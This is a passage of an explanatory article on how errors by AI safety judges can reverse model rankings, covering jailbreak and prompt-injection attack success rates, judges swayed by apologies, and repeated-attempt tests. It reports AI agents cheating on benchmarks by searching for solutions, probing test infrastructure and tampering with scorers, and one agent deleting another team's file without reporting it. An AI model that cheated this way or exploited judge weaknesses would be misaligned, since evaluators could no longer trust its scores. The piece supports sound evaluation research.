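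Some judges are less steady than Gemini. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged Arena-Hard several times, the models in its top three differed between more than half of the pairs of runs. A few repeated runs are worthwhile for a judge like this, if only to reveal that its rankings are unstable.

Running a judge again can't reveal the mistakes it makes every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts between runs, but it put about 3 of the 45 pairs of models in a different order from Gemini. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on the order of 13 pairs, mostly in the middle of the ranking. All the judges saw the same prompts and answers, so the choice of prompts can't explain these disagreements. Some of them may come from answers that were cut off at a length limit, which the judges may have treated differently.

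Ayyagari also checked 15 comparisons where there was reason to expect a particular winner, such as a newer version of a model against an older one. Twelve came out as expected in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight did so with every judge. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right when they disagreed. It also tested general answer quality, and agreement between judges could be higher or lower on whether a response is harmful.

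## When does grading error reverse a comparison?

Equal error rates keep models in the right order, but if a judge treats two models' responses differently, the less safe model can get the better score. Call the models A and B. Subtracting B's flagged rate from A's and collecting terms gives

flagged gap = (average J × true gap) + (false-positive gap × (1 − average true rate)) + (sensitivity gap × average true rate)

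Each gap is A's figure minus B's, and each average is the mean of the two figures. The first term is the real difference in safety, shrunk by J. The other two terms can be nonzero even if the models are equally safe. The order reverses when the sum of those two terms has the opposite sign to the first term and is larger in size.

Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful responses from both models but raises more false alarms on B:

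| | True rate | Specificity | Harmful responses flagged | False alarms | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24% | 0.98 | 21.6% | 1.5% | 23.1% |
| Model B | 20% | 0.93 | 18.0% | 5.6% | 23.6% |

A is less safe than B but looks slightly safer. The real difference in safety raises A's flagged rate by 3.4 points relative to B's (0.855 × 4), but A's lower false alarm rate reduces it by 3.9 points (5 × 0.78), so A's flagged rate is about half a point below B's.

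False alarms matter so much here because most responses are harmless. A 4.4-point difference in the false-positive rate is enough to make the two scores equal. If the judge's specificity were 0.98 on both models, its sensitivity on A would have to fall from 0.90 to about 0.75 to have the same effect. Differences in sensitivity matter more when most responses are harmful, as in a test of strong jailbreaks against a weak model.

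A larger test makes this kind of mistake more likely. A looks safer about 60% of the time with 1,000 responses from each model, and more than 99% of the time with 100,000 from each. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect when several judges vote. In its invented example, a coding expert prefers a terse but correct program, while two general-purpose judges prefer a polished one with a fatal bug. Pooling the votes gives the correct program only 31% of the wins, and collecting more votes makes the wrong order look more certain.

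### Equal accuracy is not enough

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack gets a harmful response from a system. They argue that comparing two such rates is meaningful under two conditions.

The paper's first condition is conceptual coherence, which means that the two probabilities must be worth comparing. They aren't if one is for a single attempt and the other is for the best of several hundred. The paper gives the analogy of a medical study that compares three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one. Even a statistically significant difference between them wouldn't be evidence for the new treatment.

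The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate must accurately measure its own probability. Differential error violates this condition even when the prompts and the judge are the same. In their example of two equally unsafe systems, the stated figures imply these error rates:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.90 |
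| False-positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Expected reported rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge has the same accuracy and the same J on both systems, but it is more likely to label B's responses harmful, which raises both its sensitivity and its false-positive rate on B. If those error rates stayed the same, B's true rate would have to fall to 27% for its reported rate to match A's. B could therefore produce harmful responses at just over half A's true rate and still look no safer.

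Chouldechova and colleagues add that equal AUC isn't enough either. AUC measures how well a judge's scores separate harmful responses from harmless ones, whatever threshold the judge uses. A judge can have the same AUC for two systems and still be stricter with one of them.

A judge's accuracy limits how far grading errors can distort a comparison. If a judge mislabels 5% of a model's responses, the flagged rate is within 5 points of the true rate. So when the judge is 95% accurate on both models, any gap above 10 points between their flagged rates must have the right sign, apart from sampling error. At 80% accuracy on both, the gap has to exceed 40 points. These thresholds assume the worst case, in which every mistake on one model is a false alarm and every mistake on the other is a missed harm. Calculating them requires knowing the judge's accuracy on each model separately, and Chouldechova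 and colleagues observe that jailbreak studies rarely report this.

### Why a judge treats two models differently

Apologies in responses are one measured cause of reversed comparisons. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether adding superficial features to responses changed the verdicts of 11 judges from five model families. They used 2,303 pairs of responses to safety-related prompts. For the apology test, they put a sentence like "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" before a response and left the rest unchanged, even when the rest was ten tweets promoting a conspiracy theory.

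Each judge first compared a response with an apologetic copy of the same response. The two are equally safe, so the right verdict is a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time. Eight of the other ten judges also favored the apologetic copy, by 39 to 83 percentage points.

A more realistic test compared responses from two different models and added the apology to every response from one of them. This moved that model's win rate by up to 15 points, again with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The effect is much smaller because the two responses usually differ in ways that matter more than an apology. But 15 points still exceeds the gap between many pairs of models. The direction of the effect also depended on the judge, and with Command R the apologetic model's win rate fell by 8 points.

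Length mattered much less. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had responses rewritten to be longer with the same meaning, no judge's win rates moved by more than 2.5 points. Adding a fake source lowered a model's win rate by up to 8 points with some judges, and adding a friendly closing offer of help made almost no difference. The order of the two responses had the largest effect, up to 29 points, but evaluators can cancel it by showing the judge each pair in both orders.

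These judges are older, and they chose the safer of two responses instead of labelling each one. In a test with yes-or-no labels, the judge would probably have lower sensitivity on harmful responses that start with an apology. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.90 on ordinary harmful responses and 0.60 on those that start with an apology, with a false-positive rate of 5% throughout. Model X gives harmful responses 30% of the time and apologises in half of them, so the judge flags 26% of its responses. Model Y gives harmful responses 27% of the time and never apologises, so the judge flags 28% of its responses, and X gets the better score despite being less safe.

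Checking the judge against human labels might not reveal the problem. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily harder to fool. If 80% of the safe responses in a calibration set contain an apology, a judge that relies mostly on apologies will do well on that set but badly on a model that apologises and then complies. Panels of judges chosen with these weaknesses in mind were more robust, but even the best panel was still swayed by superficial features.

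Chouldechova and colleagues collect other examples from earlier research:

- Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of behaving safely that Andriushchenko and colleagues' judges often mistook for harm, whether the judge was a set of rules or GPT-4. Other models rarely caused this mistake.
- Mazeika and colleagues found that reported attack success rates fall as the tested model's outputs get longer. Changing error rates could plausibly explain this, although the rewriting experiment above suggests that length alone has little effect on a judge.
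- Wataoka and colleagues documented that judges can prefer their own outputs.

A judge that is lenient towards its own model family would have lower sensitivity on that family's responses, which could matter when a model grades its own developer's models alongside competitors'. But Yu and colleagues, whose ranking method looks for such patterns, treat this favouritism as a possibility and not a general finding. An evaluator can check for it by regrading the same responses with a judge from another family and seeing whether the scores of one developer's models all shift relative to the rest, though this misses any bias the judges share.

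Judges can also mistake answers that sound harmful but contain nothing useful for successful attacks. Mei and colleagues found that common judges do this with some made-up answers. Jailbreaks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may produce more of these answers because they confuse the model, which would make such jailbreaks look more effective than they are. A shared judge can therefore distort a comparison between attacks as well as one between models. In another study, the judge even flagged responses that consisted only of an end-of-text marker, until the researchers filtered them out. Flagging a useless answer is a mistake if the test measures real help, but it may be correct if the test measures willingness to help with a harmful request.

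### Differential error in a hacking test

Rules can have differential error too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. A model passed a task if it submitted the right secret code, but it could get the code without solving the task by searching the internet for a published solution or reading files in the test's infrastructure. Under the baseline prompt, models passed 41.5% of runs but solved the task without cheating in only 26.1%.

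If the test is meant to measure hacking skill, every cheated pass is a false positive. On average, about 21% of the runs without a genuine solution still passed, but the error varied greatly between models. One never cheated, while cheating multiplied some models' scores by as much as five. At that level, a model with a pass rate of 40% would have solved only 8% of the tasks but would still rank above a model that solved 30% without cheating.

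### Before and after a safety measure

The same formula applies when A and B are one model before and after a safety intervention. A new training method or system prompt can change how responses read as well as how harmful they are, and either change can affect the flagged rate.

Suppose a model has a true rate of 10%, and the example judge flags 13.5% of its responses. These are three invented measures and their results:

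| Effect of the measure | New true rate | Change in the judge's errors | New flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less harm, same style | 6% | None | 10.1% |
| Same harm, but with apologies and warnings | 10% | Sensitivity falls to 0.70 | 11.5% |
| Less harm, with careful partial answers in place of flat refusals | 6% | False-positive rate rises to 10% | 14.8% |

The measure in the second row does nothing for safety but appears to reduce harm by 15%. The one in the third row reduces harm by 40% but appears to make the model worse. A developer that relied on the flagged rates would keep the useless measure and drop the useful one.

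*Remembering More, Risking More* found a real case of this, in which giving assistants memory made the judge quicker to flag harmless replies.

Kouremetis also tested whether a prompt can stop models from cheating. A strict prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The measured rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under this prompt. The remaining cheating involved fewer web searches and more probing of the test's infrastructure.

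Auditing every run protects against much of this problem. A judge that detects web searches more reliably than probing would have overstated the improvement. Suppose it catches 95% of web searches and 50% of probing, and web searches fall from 90% to 50% of cheating cases. Its sensitivity would drop from about 0.91 to 0.73. Ignoring false alarms, the measured cheating rate would fall from 30% to 6%, or almost fivefold, when the true rate fell fourfold.

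### How large would the error have to be?

Often nobody has measured a judge's error rates on each model. An evaluator can still ask how much those rates would have to differ between models to reverse the result. Statisticians call this a tipping-point analysis, and they use it in clinical trials to see whether missing patient results could overturn a finding.

The tipping point is where the two models have the same true rate and grading error explains the whole flagged gap. If only false alarms on the model with the higher score are to blame, then

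share of its harmless responses wrongly flagged = (higher rate − lower rate) / (1 − lower rate)

If only missed harms on the model with the lower score are to blame, then

share of its harmful responses missed = 1 − lower rate / higher rate

The evaluator then compares these figures with the grading errors that audits have found on similar responses. A result is fragile if ordinary errors could reverse it, and sturdy if only errors larger than any yet observed could.

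### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. The rates were 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

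This table gives the tipping points for neighbouring pairs from those five. Each of the last two columns assumes the grader made no other kind of mistake.

| Lower and higher score | Rates | Honest runs wrongly flagged for the higher-scoring model | Cheats missed for the lower-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra and Fable | 0.8% and 4.1% | 3.3% | 80% |
| Fable and Neon | 4.1% and 8.0% | 4.1% | 49% |
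| Neon and Grok | 8.0% and 50.9% | 47% | 84% |
| Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.9% and 62.8% | 24% | 19% |

Plausible grading errors don't explain the gap between Neon and Grok. False alarms could account for it only if the grader wrongly flagged nearly half of Grok's honest runs and none of Neon's, a bigger difference than any audit above found between two sets of responses. Even if the grader also missed half of Neon's cheats, it would still have to wrongly flag 42% of Grok's honest runs. We can therefore safely conclude that Astra, Fable and Neon cheat less in these scenarios than Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash do.

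The order of Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash is less certain, although their rates are 12 points apart. It would reverse if the grader missed slightly more than 19% of Grok's cheats and made no other mistakes. It would also reverse with smaller errors of both kinds, such as missing 10% of Grok's cheats and wrongly flagging 15% of Flash's honest runs. Errors of this size are plausible, because the judge's false-positive rates on the two sets of replies in the memory study differed by 12 points.

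The three best models are harder to assess. The grader flagged only 0.8% of Astra's runs, so its false-positive rate on Astra can't be much above 0.8%, although 3% or 4% would be unremarkable for an AI judge. For Astra and Fable to be equally honest, the same grader would need a false-positive rate at least 3 percentage points higher on Fable, and about four in five of its flags on Fable would have to be wrong. That could happen if Fable did something innocent that resembles cheating, but it is less likely to result from general noise in the grader.

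Misgrading a single scenario could reverse a comparison. Each of the 25 scenarios contributes 4 points to the average, so if the grader misread one model's usual behaviour in one scenario, that model's score could rise by up to 4 points. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. People could reasonably disagree about whether this is cheating or carelessness. If one model tends to do this, the grader's choice between the two could decide whether it ranks above or below the next model.

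Sampling error is also large at this end of the list. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, but doesn't give the total number of runs. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, is 1.2% to 7.8%. If Fable's interval is similar, chance alone could probably explain the difference between Fable and Neon.

### How the grading method changes what is plausible

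The tracker's main page doesn't specify whether a script, a judge or a person decides if an agent cheated. This matters because these methods make different mistakes, as other tests of cheating show.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This should keep false alarms very low for every model. If Gray Swan's grader worked this way, false alarms would be unlikely to explain the gap between Astra and Fable. But this method can miss cheats that nobody planted, so its sensitivity could still be lower for a model that finds its own shortcuts.

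*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on programming problems: hidden tests, a check for edits to the test files, and AI judges. It checked all three against human review and found that the AI judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases and that the hidden tests added little. Grading error rates are therefore more likely to differ between two models if one cheats blatantly and the other does things that are hard to classify.

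CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, has AI reviewers read the full record of a run. The reviewers get a list of known kinds of cheating for that test, with examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category. Clear examples should make grading more consistent, but a reviewer may still be better at recognising the kinds of cheating on the list than other kinds. A model that cheats in new ways would then look more honest than it is.

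Estimates of cheating on hacking tests vary widely. Kouremetis reports that the US standards agency NIST, of which CAISI is part, found cheating in 0.3% of records from the hacking test Cybench. Kouremetis's own audit found it in 37.1% of baseline passes, equal to about 15% of all baseline runs. The two figures come from different runs, so grading may explain only part of the difference. Still, they are a reason not to dismiss the possibility that a grader misses most of a model's cheats, as the 80% in the table would require.

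### Calibration labels for each model

The direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of each model's responses and to correct each model's score using its own labels. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and, where it matters, each jailbreak method. Pooling the labels from all the models isn't a substitute, because applying the same correction to every score can't change the models' order.

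Labelling each model's responses separately takes many labels when the models are close. In the first example, models A and B had true rates of 24% and 20%. With human labels alone, it takes about 1,680 labelled responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level. If the judge also grades 10,000 responses from each, tuned prediction-powered inference reduces the number to about 550. The total grows with the number of models, not the number of pairs, so the 20 models in Gray Swan's cheating test would need 11,000 labels at 550 each.

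A quick check that the judge has similar error rates on both models takes less work but can give false reassurance. Suppose people label 50 harmless responses from each model. If the judge's specificity is 0.98 on A and 0.93 on B, it would raise, on average, about one false alarm on A and three or four on B, a gap that could easily be due to chance. An 80% chance of detecting the difference in specificity requires roughly 270 harmless responses from each model, even though the difference is large enough to reverse the ranking.

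Tipping points can show where a small number of labels would be most useful. For Astra and Fable, a reviewer could start by reading all the runs in which the grader flagged Fable, since there are few of them, to see whether false alarms explain Fable's higher score. The other possibility is that the grader missed most of Astra's cheats. For Astra to match Fable's 4.1%, about 3.3% of Astra's unflagged runs would have to contain a missed cheat. If they did, a random sample of 90 unflagged runs would have less than a 5% chance of containing none. So 90 clean runs would be good evidence that missed cheats don't explain the gap, provided the sample covers many scenarios instead of several repeats of a few.

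Comparing Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash would take more work, because both have many flagged and many unflagged runs. With human labels alone, distinguishing rates of 50.9% and 62.8% takes about 270 runs from each model. An agent's run can include hundreds of commands and messages, so labelling one can take much longer than labelling a chatbot's reply.

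## What happens when one flagged attempt out of many counts as a success?

Many robustness tests send a model the same harmful request repeatedly, because a model that refuses once may comply the next time. They count the attack as successful if the judge flags any response. Under this rule, even a small false-positive rate can produce a very high attack success rate.

Suppose the model never complies. The judge leaves each harmless response unflagged with a probability of one minus its false-positive rate. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it leaves all N responses unflagged is that probability raised to the power N. So

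chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − false-positive rate)^N

| Attempts per request | False-positive rate 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | over 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | over 99% | 63% |

The first column shows the example judge, which after 100 attempts would mark nearly every request as successfully attacked, even though the model refused every time. To keep the share of requests wrongly marked this way below 5% after 100 attempts, a judge would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, or one false alarm per 2,000 harmless responses.

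Missed harms matter much less, because the judge gets another chance each time the model complies. Treat the whole request as the thing being graded, and compare a request that drew exactly one harmful response with a request that drew none. Youden's J is then

J for the whole request = J × specificity^(N − 1)

For the example judge, this is 0.85 with one attempt, 0.54 with 10 and 0.005 with 100. A judge that grades single responses well is therefore almost useless when one flag in 100 attempts counts as a success.

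If a judge has the same error rates on two models, it still ranks them correctly on average, but the measured gap between them can nearly vanish. Suppose model A never complies and model B complies on 1% of attempts. After 100 attempts at each request, B has complied at least once on 63% of requests and A on none. The example judge would give success rates of about 99.8% for B and 99.4% for A, and detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 5,000 requests to each model.

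### When the judge repeats its mistakes

The formula can be accurate when mistakes are spread fairly evenly. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, studied almost 3 million mammograms from about 900,000 women. In annual screening, 6.8% of 3D mammograms and 8.2% of standard digital ones led to a false alarm. The formula predicts that over ten screenings, 50.5% of women screened with 3D mammograms and 57.5% of those screened with standard digital ones would have at least one false alarm. Using a statistical model, Ho and colleagues estimated 49.6% and 56.3%.

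AI judges probably repeat their mistakes more often than they would by chance, because a model's responses to the same request tend to be similar. Suppose a judge wrongly flags half of the harmless responses to a tenth of the requests, and none of the rest. Its average false-positive rate is 5%, but it raises a false alarm on only about 10% of requests, whether there are 10 attempts or 100. Whenever the rate varies between requests, false alarms accumulate more slowly than the formula predicts, but the average rate alone isn't enough to calculate how much more slowly.

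Real successes slow down over repeated attempts for the same reason. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) describes a small Llama model that solves maths problems on 27% of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts, but it actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 in one test of prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the model reads. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on the first attempt in 17.8% of cases and at least once within 200 attempts in 78.6%. If each attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate would have passed 99% by the 24th attempt.

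### Selecting for mistakes

Repeated attempts also change which responses get flagged. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a set of tests. A faulty program that passes is like a false alarm in a safety evaluation. The share of passing programs that were faulty rose with the number of attempts. This happened because the models solved the easy tasks early, leaving the hard ones, where faulty programs were more likely to pass.

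The same thing would happen in a safety test. Suppose a model complies with half of the requests on 30% of attempts and always refuses the other half, and the test stops retrying each request once the example judge flags a response. If the first flag comes on attempt 1, the response has a 76% chance of being truly harmful. The chance falls to 56% on attempt 5 and 24% on attempt 10, because by then most of the requests still being tried are ones the model always refuses.

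Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured this effect on maths answers that an automatic checker had accepted. People found that 28% of the accepted answers were wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two AI judges that rechecked the answers found only about a quarter to a half as many errors as people did, so relying on either judge would have missed much of the problem.

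Some methods make a fixed number of attempts and keep the response with the highest harmfulness score. This also favours the judge's mistakes, because every extra harmless response is another chance for the judge to wrongly give a very high score. Iyengar shows that as the number of attempts grows, the precision of the chosen response approaches the precision of the judge's very highest scores. Suppose 2% of responses are harmful, and the judge gives its top score to 40% of those and to 1% of harmless ones. With enough attempts, nearly every request will have a top-scoring response, but 55% of the chosen responses will be harmless. Another judge's top scores might be more reliable than its other flags, so an evaluator has to measure their precision separately.

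Choosing the response with one model and grading it with another doesn't necessarily help. Chouldechova and colleagues found that choosing the response with a separate scorer, instead of the judge that graded it, lowered the attack success rate only modestly. The scorer had the same kind of training as the judge, on different data from the same source, so the two may have shared many mistakes.

### The "Coin Flip" audit

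*A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026, is the largest human check of these problems. It tested four open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. It tried five ways of prompting, one of which made up to 10,000 attempts per request. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it flagged. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' verdicts, they agreed with 95%.

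Four other judges did little better than guessing when tested against these labels on 2,746 responses, half of them harmful. One judge was right on 45% of one model's responses to plain requests and on 58% of another's. Changing the threshold for a flag didn't fix this. For one judge on one model, the AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 (guessing gives 0.5), depending on the prompting method.

The paper reports that the 6,642 labels include "1437, 78%" harmful responses and "5205, 22%" harmless ones. The percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of the total. The paper also reports that the number of responses falls as the harm score rises, which fits a mostly harmless set. StrongREJECT's precision on these responses was therefore 22%. Its precision on an ordinary test could differ, because the researchers chose how many responses to label from each combination of model and method.

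These errors could change which method looked best. In one comparison, the method with the most attempts had the highest reported attack success rate. It fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision on that method.

Besides hiding StrongREJECT's misses, the screening removed most plain refusals, so the four judges' accuracy was measured mainly on hard cases. If 95% of a test's responses are refusals that a judge always grades correctly, and it guesses on the rest, its overall accuracy is 97.5%. So the near-chance accuracy in the audit is compatible with the high agreement earlier studies reported. But when one flag is enough for a success, the hard cases decide the result, so 97.5% overall accuracy gives little assurance that the result is right.

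Some of the errors may also come from different definitions of harm. The labellers counted partial compliance as harmful, as well as instructions that wouldn't work, as long as the model had tried to help. A judge that looks for usable harm would grade these responses differently.

Using several judges didn't solve the problem. For some requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous and still consistently disagreed with people. The three judges with legible results were each 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that the other three judges had all graded wrongly. Requiring all four judges to agree would therefore leave many false alarms.

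### How to correct a rate based on many attempts

Multiplying the attack success rate by precision is correct when each success rests on a single flagged response. If a request drew several flags, only one of them has to be right for the attack to have succeeded. With a precision of 22% and independent mistakes, the chance that at least one flag is right is 22% with one flag, 71% with five and 92% with ten. The multiplication can therefore greatly understate the success rate of a method that makes thousands of attempts, and the fall from first place to last may be partly an artefact of the correction.

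*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) made the milder correction. Two people checked 400 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. The flags were correct for 59% of responses from single attempts and 54% of responses that were the only one flagged among many attempts. Correcting for these errors, while allowing for several flags per request, barely changed success rates over 50 attempts. For one method against Llama 3.1 8B, the 50-attempt rate fell from 52% to 50%, while the single-attempt rate fell from 21% to 17%.

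However, those corrected figures don't match the stated precision of 59%. At that precision, a 21% rate would fall to 12%, but almost all the corrected single-attempt rates imply a precision of about 79%. If the 50-attempt corrections also used the higher figure, the true correction would be larger than the one reported. Requests with many flags would still mostly count as successes, unless the judge misread all the responses to a request in the same way.

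*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. This helps, but the number required has to grow with the number of attempts. In 100 attempts at a request that the model always refuses, the example judge raises five false alarms on average, and at least three 88% of the time. Requiring ten flags cuts the chance of a false success to about 3%. But that rule would also miss most real successes against a model that complies on 3% of attempts. Such a model complies at least once in 95% of 100-attempt runs, but the judge would raise at least ten flags in only 22% of them.

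A human check of whole requests avoids this trade-off. People take a random sample of the requests that the test counted as successes and read the flagged responses to each until they find one that is truly harmful. The share of requests where they find one is the precision of the many-attempts result, whether or not the judge's mistakes repeat. The check still leaves out any request where the judge missed every harmful response.

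### More attempts also raise the true rate

A success rate can rise with the number of attempts even when the judge makes no errors. If a model complies with a request on 1% of attempts, it will comply at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues use this example to criticise a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak and 31% for another. The study allowed 392 responses per request for the first jailbreak and one for the second.

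To measure the effect of repeated attempts alone, they reran part of that study on Llama 2 13B Chat. They sent 100 harmful requests at each of about 50 settings that control how random the model's responses are, collecting 49 responses per request at each setting. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as randomness increased.

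The single-attempt success rate and the rate over 49 attempts can change separately because the second depends on how success is spread across requests. If a model always complies with 20% of requests and never with the others, both rates are 20%. If it has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each attempt, the single-attempt rate is still 20%, but the rate over 49 attempts is almost 100%. In the experiment, more randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from almost zero to a small chance, so at least one of 49 attempts could succeed.

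They also sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests from another jailbreak study, 50 times each and without a jailbreak. The judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests. The original study reported 31% for a single attempt, 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreaks and less than 60% for most of the others. The judges weren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but a new jailbreak that gets 50 attempts should have to beat 50 plain repetitions of the request.

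However, the 83% doesn't show how often the model really complied. Chouldechova and colleagues assume a perfect judge in this part of their argument, and they didn't have people check the responses. If the judge's mistakes were independent, a false-positive rate of 3.5% would produce 83% from a model that never complied. The 83% also comes from a setting that makes the model's output very random. Beyer and colleagues found that another Llama model's responses became incoherent at such settings, which could make them harder to grade. Some of the 160 requests are also harmless.

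## Can results be broken down by category?

The formula for when grading error reverses the order of two models also applies to two categories of response, such as types of harm, languages or scenarios. The risk of a reversal is greater with categories, because answers about fraud and answers about violence usually differ more than two models' answers to the same prompt. Each category also has fewer responses than the whole test, and far fewer human labels.

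Suppose half of a test's responses are about fraud and half are about violence. In both categories, 10% of responses are harmful and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90. But the judge raises more false alarms on violence, where harmless answers often contain alarming words.

| | True rate | Specificity | Flagged rate | Corrected with the pooled specificity | Corrected with its own specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
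| Fraud | 10% | 0.98 | 10.8% | 5.7% | 10% |
| Violence | 10% | 0.90 | 18% | 14.3% | 10% |
| Both together | 10% | 0.94 | 14.4% | 10% | 10% |

An evaluator who measured the judge on a mixture of fraud and violence cases would find a specificity of 0.94. The Rogan–Gladen correction with that figure gives exactly the right total, but it widens the false gap between the two categories from 7.2 points to 8.6.

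This happens because the correction subtracts the same 6 points of false alarms from both categories, which is too much for fraud and too little for violence. It then divides both results by a J of 0.84, which widens the gap. Prediction-powered inference with pooled labels distorts the comparison slightly less, because it only subtracts the judge's average excess of 4.4 points from each category, leaving the false gap at 7.2 points. With either method, checking the accuracy of the corrected total won't reveal the problem.

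### Error rates by type of harm

Real judges can differ this much between categories. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had people label 1,250 responses from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 for four types of harm. GPT-5 then graded the same responses, using Microsoft's public definitions of each harm. Their error counts give these rates:

| | Harmful according to people | Flagged by the judge | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Corrected with pooled error rates |
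|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 4.6% | 3.8% | 1.9% | 0.41 | −2.4% |
| Hate | 3.0% | 5.4% | 4.0% | 0.49 | 1.3% |
| Violence | 2.6% | 11.1% | 9.7% | 0.64 | 14.6% |
| Self-harm | 1.4% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.39 | −1.9% |
| Average | 2.9% | 6.1% | 4.8% | 0.48 | 2.9% |

According to the human labels, sexual content was the most common harm. The judge gave it the lowest rate of the four categories and gave violence by far the highest. The pooled correction recovers the right average, but it puts violence at more than five times its human-labeled rate and gives two categories negative rates. Setting those two rates to zero would raise the average to 4.0%, making it wrong too.

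By the same calculation, another judge, DeepSeek V3.1, flagged about 4.2% of responses for hate, 2.9% for violence, 1.8% for sexual content and 0.7% for self-harm. So the worst category was violence according to one judge, hate according to DeepSeek V3.1 and sexual content according to people.

Most of GPT-5's false alarms (143 of 233) were on safe text, such as a refusal or an offer of crisis support, that mentioned something close to a harm. Most of its misses (63 of 76) were on harmful material with an educational, fictional or similar framing. Each kind of text is more common in some categories than in others, so error rates would probably differ between categories with other judges too. The exact figures are less certain, because only 18 responses contained self-harm, and a single annotator labelled more than half of the 1,250.

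### Error rates by language

Government AI safety institutes and offices from several countries tested two open-weight models in ten languages. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that the judge and the human annotators disagreed 18.9% of the time in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, the rate was 5% or less.

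Most commonly, the judge and the human labelers disagreed about responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the judge often marked as harmless. If nearly all the Japanese disagreements were of this kind, the judge would have understated the Japanese harm rate by almost 19 points. According to the human labels, every language's harm rate was within about 10 to 15 points of the English rate, so an error that large could have hidden the largest real difference in the study.

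The disagreement rates aren't fully comparable across languages. The Cantonese test had no jailbreak prompts, which produced the most disagreements in every non-English language tested on them (though they were also 36% of the full prompt set). The low Cantonese disagreement rate may therefore partly reflect an easier test. The correct answer could also depend on location. One prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as copyrighted, but the Cantonese annotators worked in Canada, where the copyright had expired.

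Other studies also find that judges' accuracy is uneven. In *To Lie or Not to Lie* (2026), three judges usually matched people more than 85% of the time on whether a model had agreed to write misinformation, but they did notably worse in Igbo. *IndicSafe* (2026) used 3,000 human labels to check GPT-4o as a judge of responses in South Asian languages, and reported an average kappa of 0.64 across harm categories and 0.63 across languages. An average can hide a language where the judge does badly. But a low kappa in one language wouldn't prove that the judge does badly there, since kappa also falls when harm is rare.

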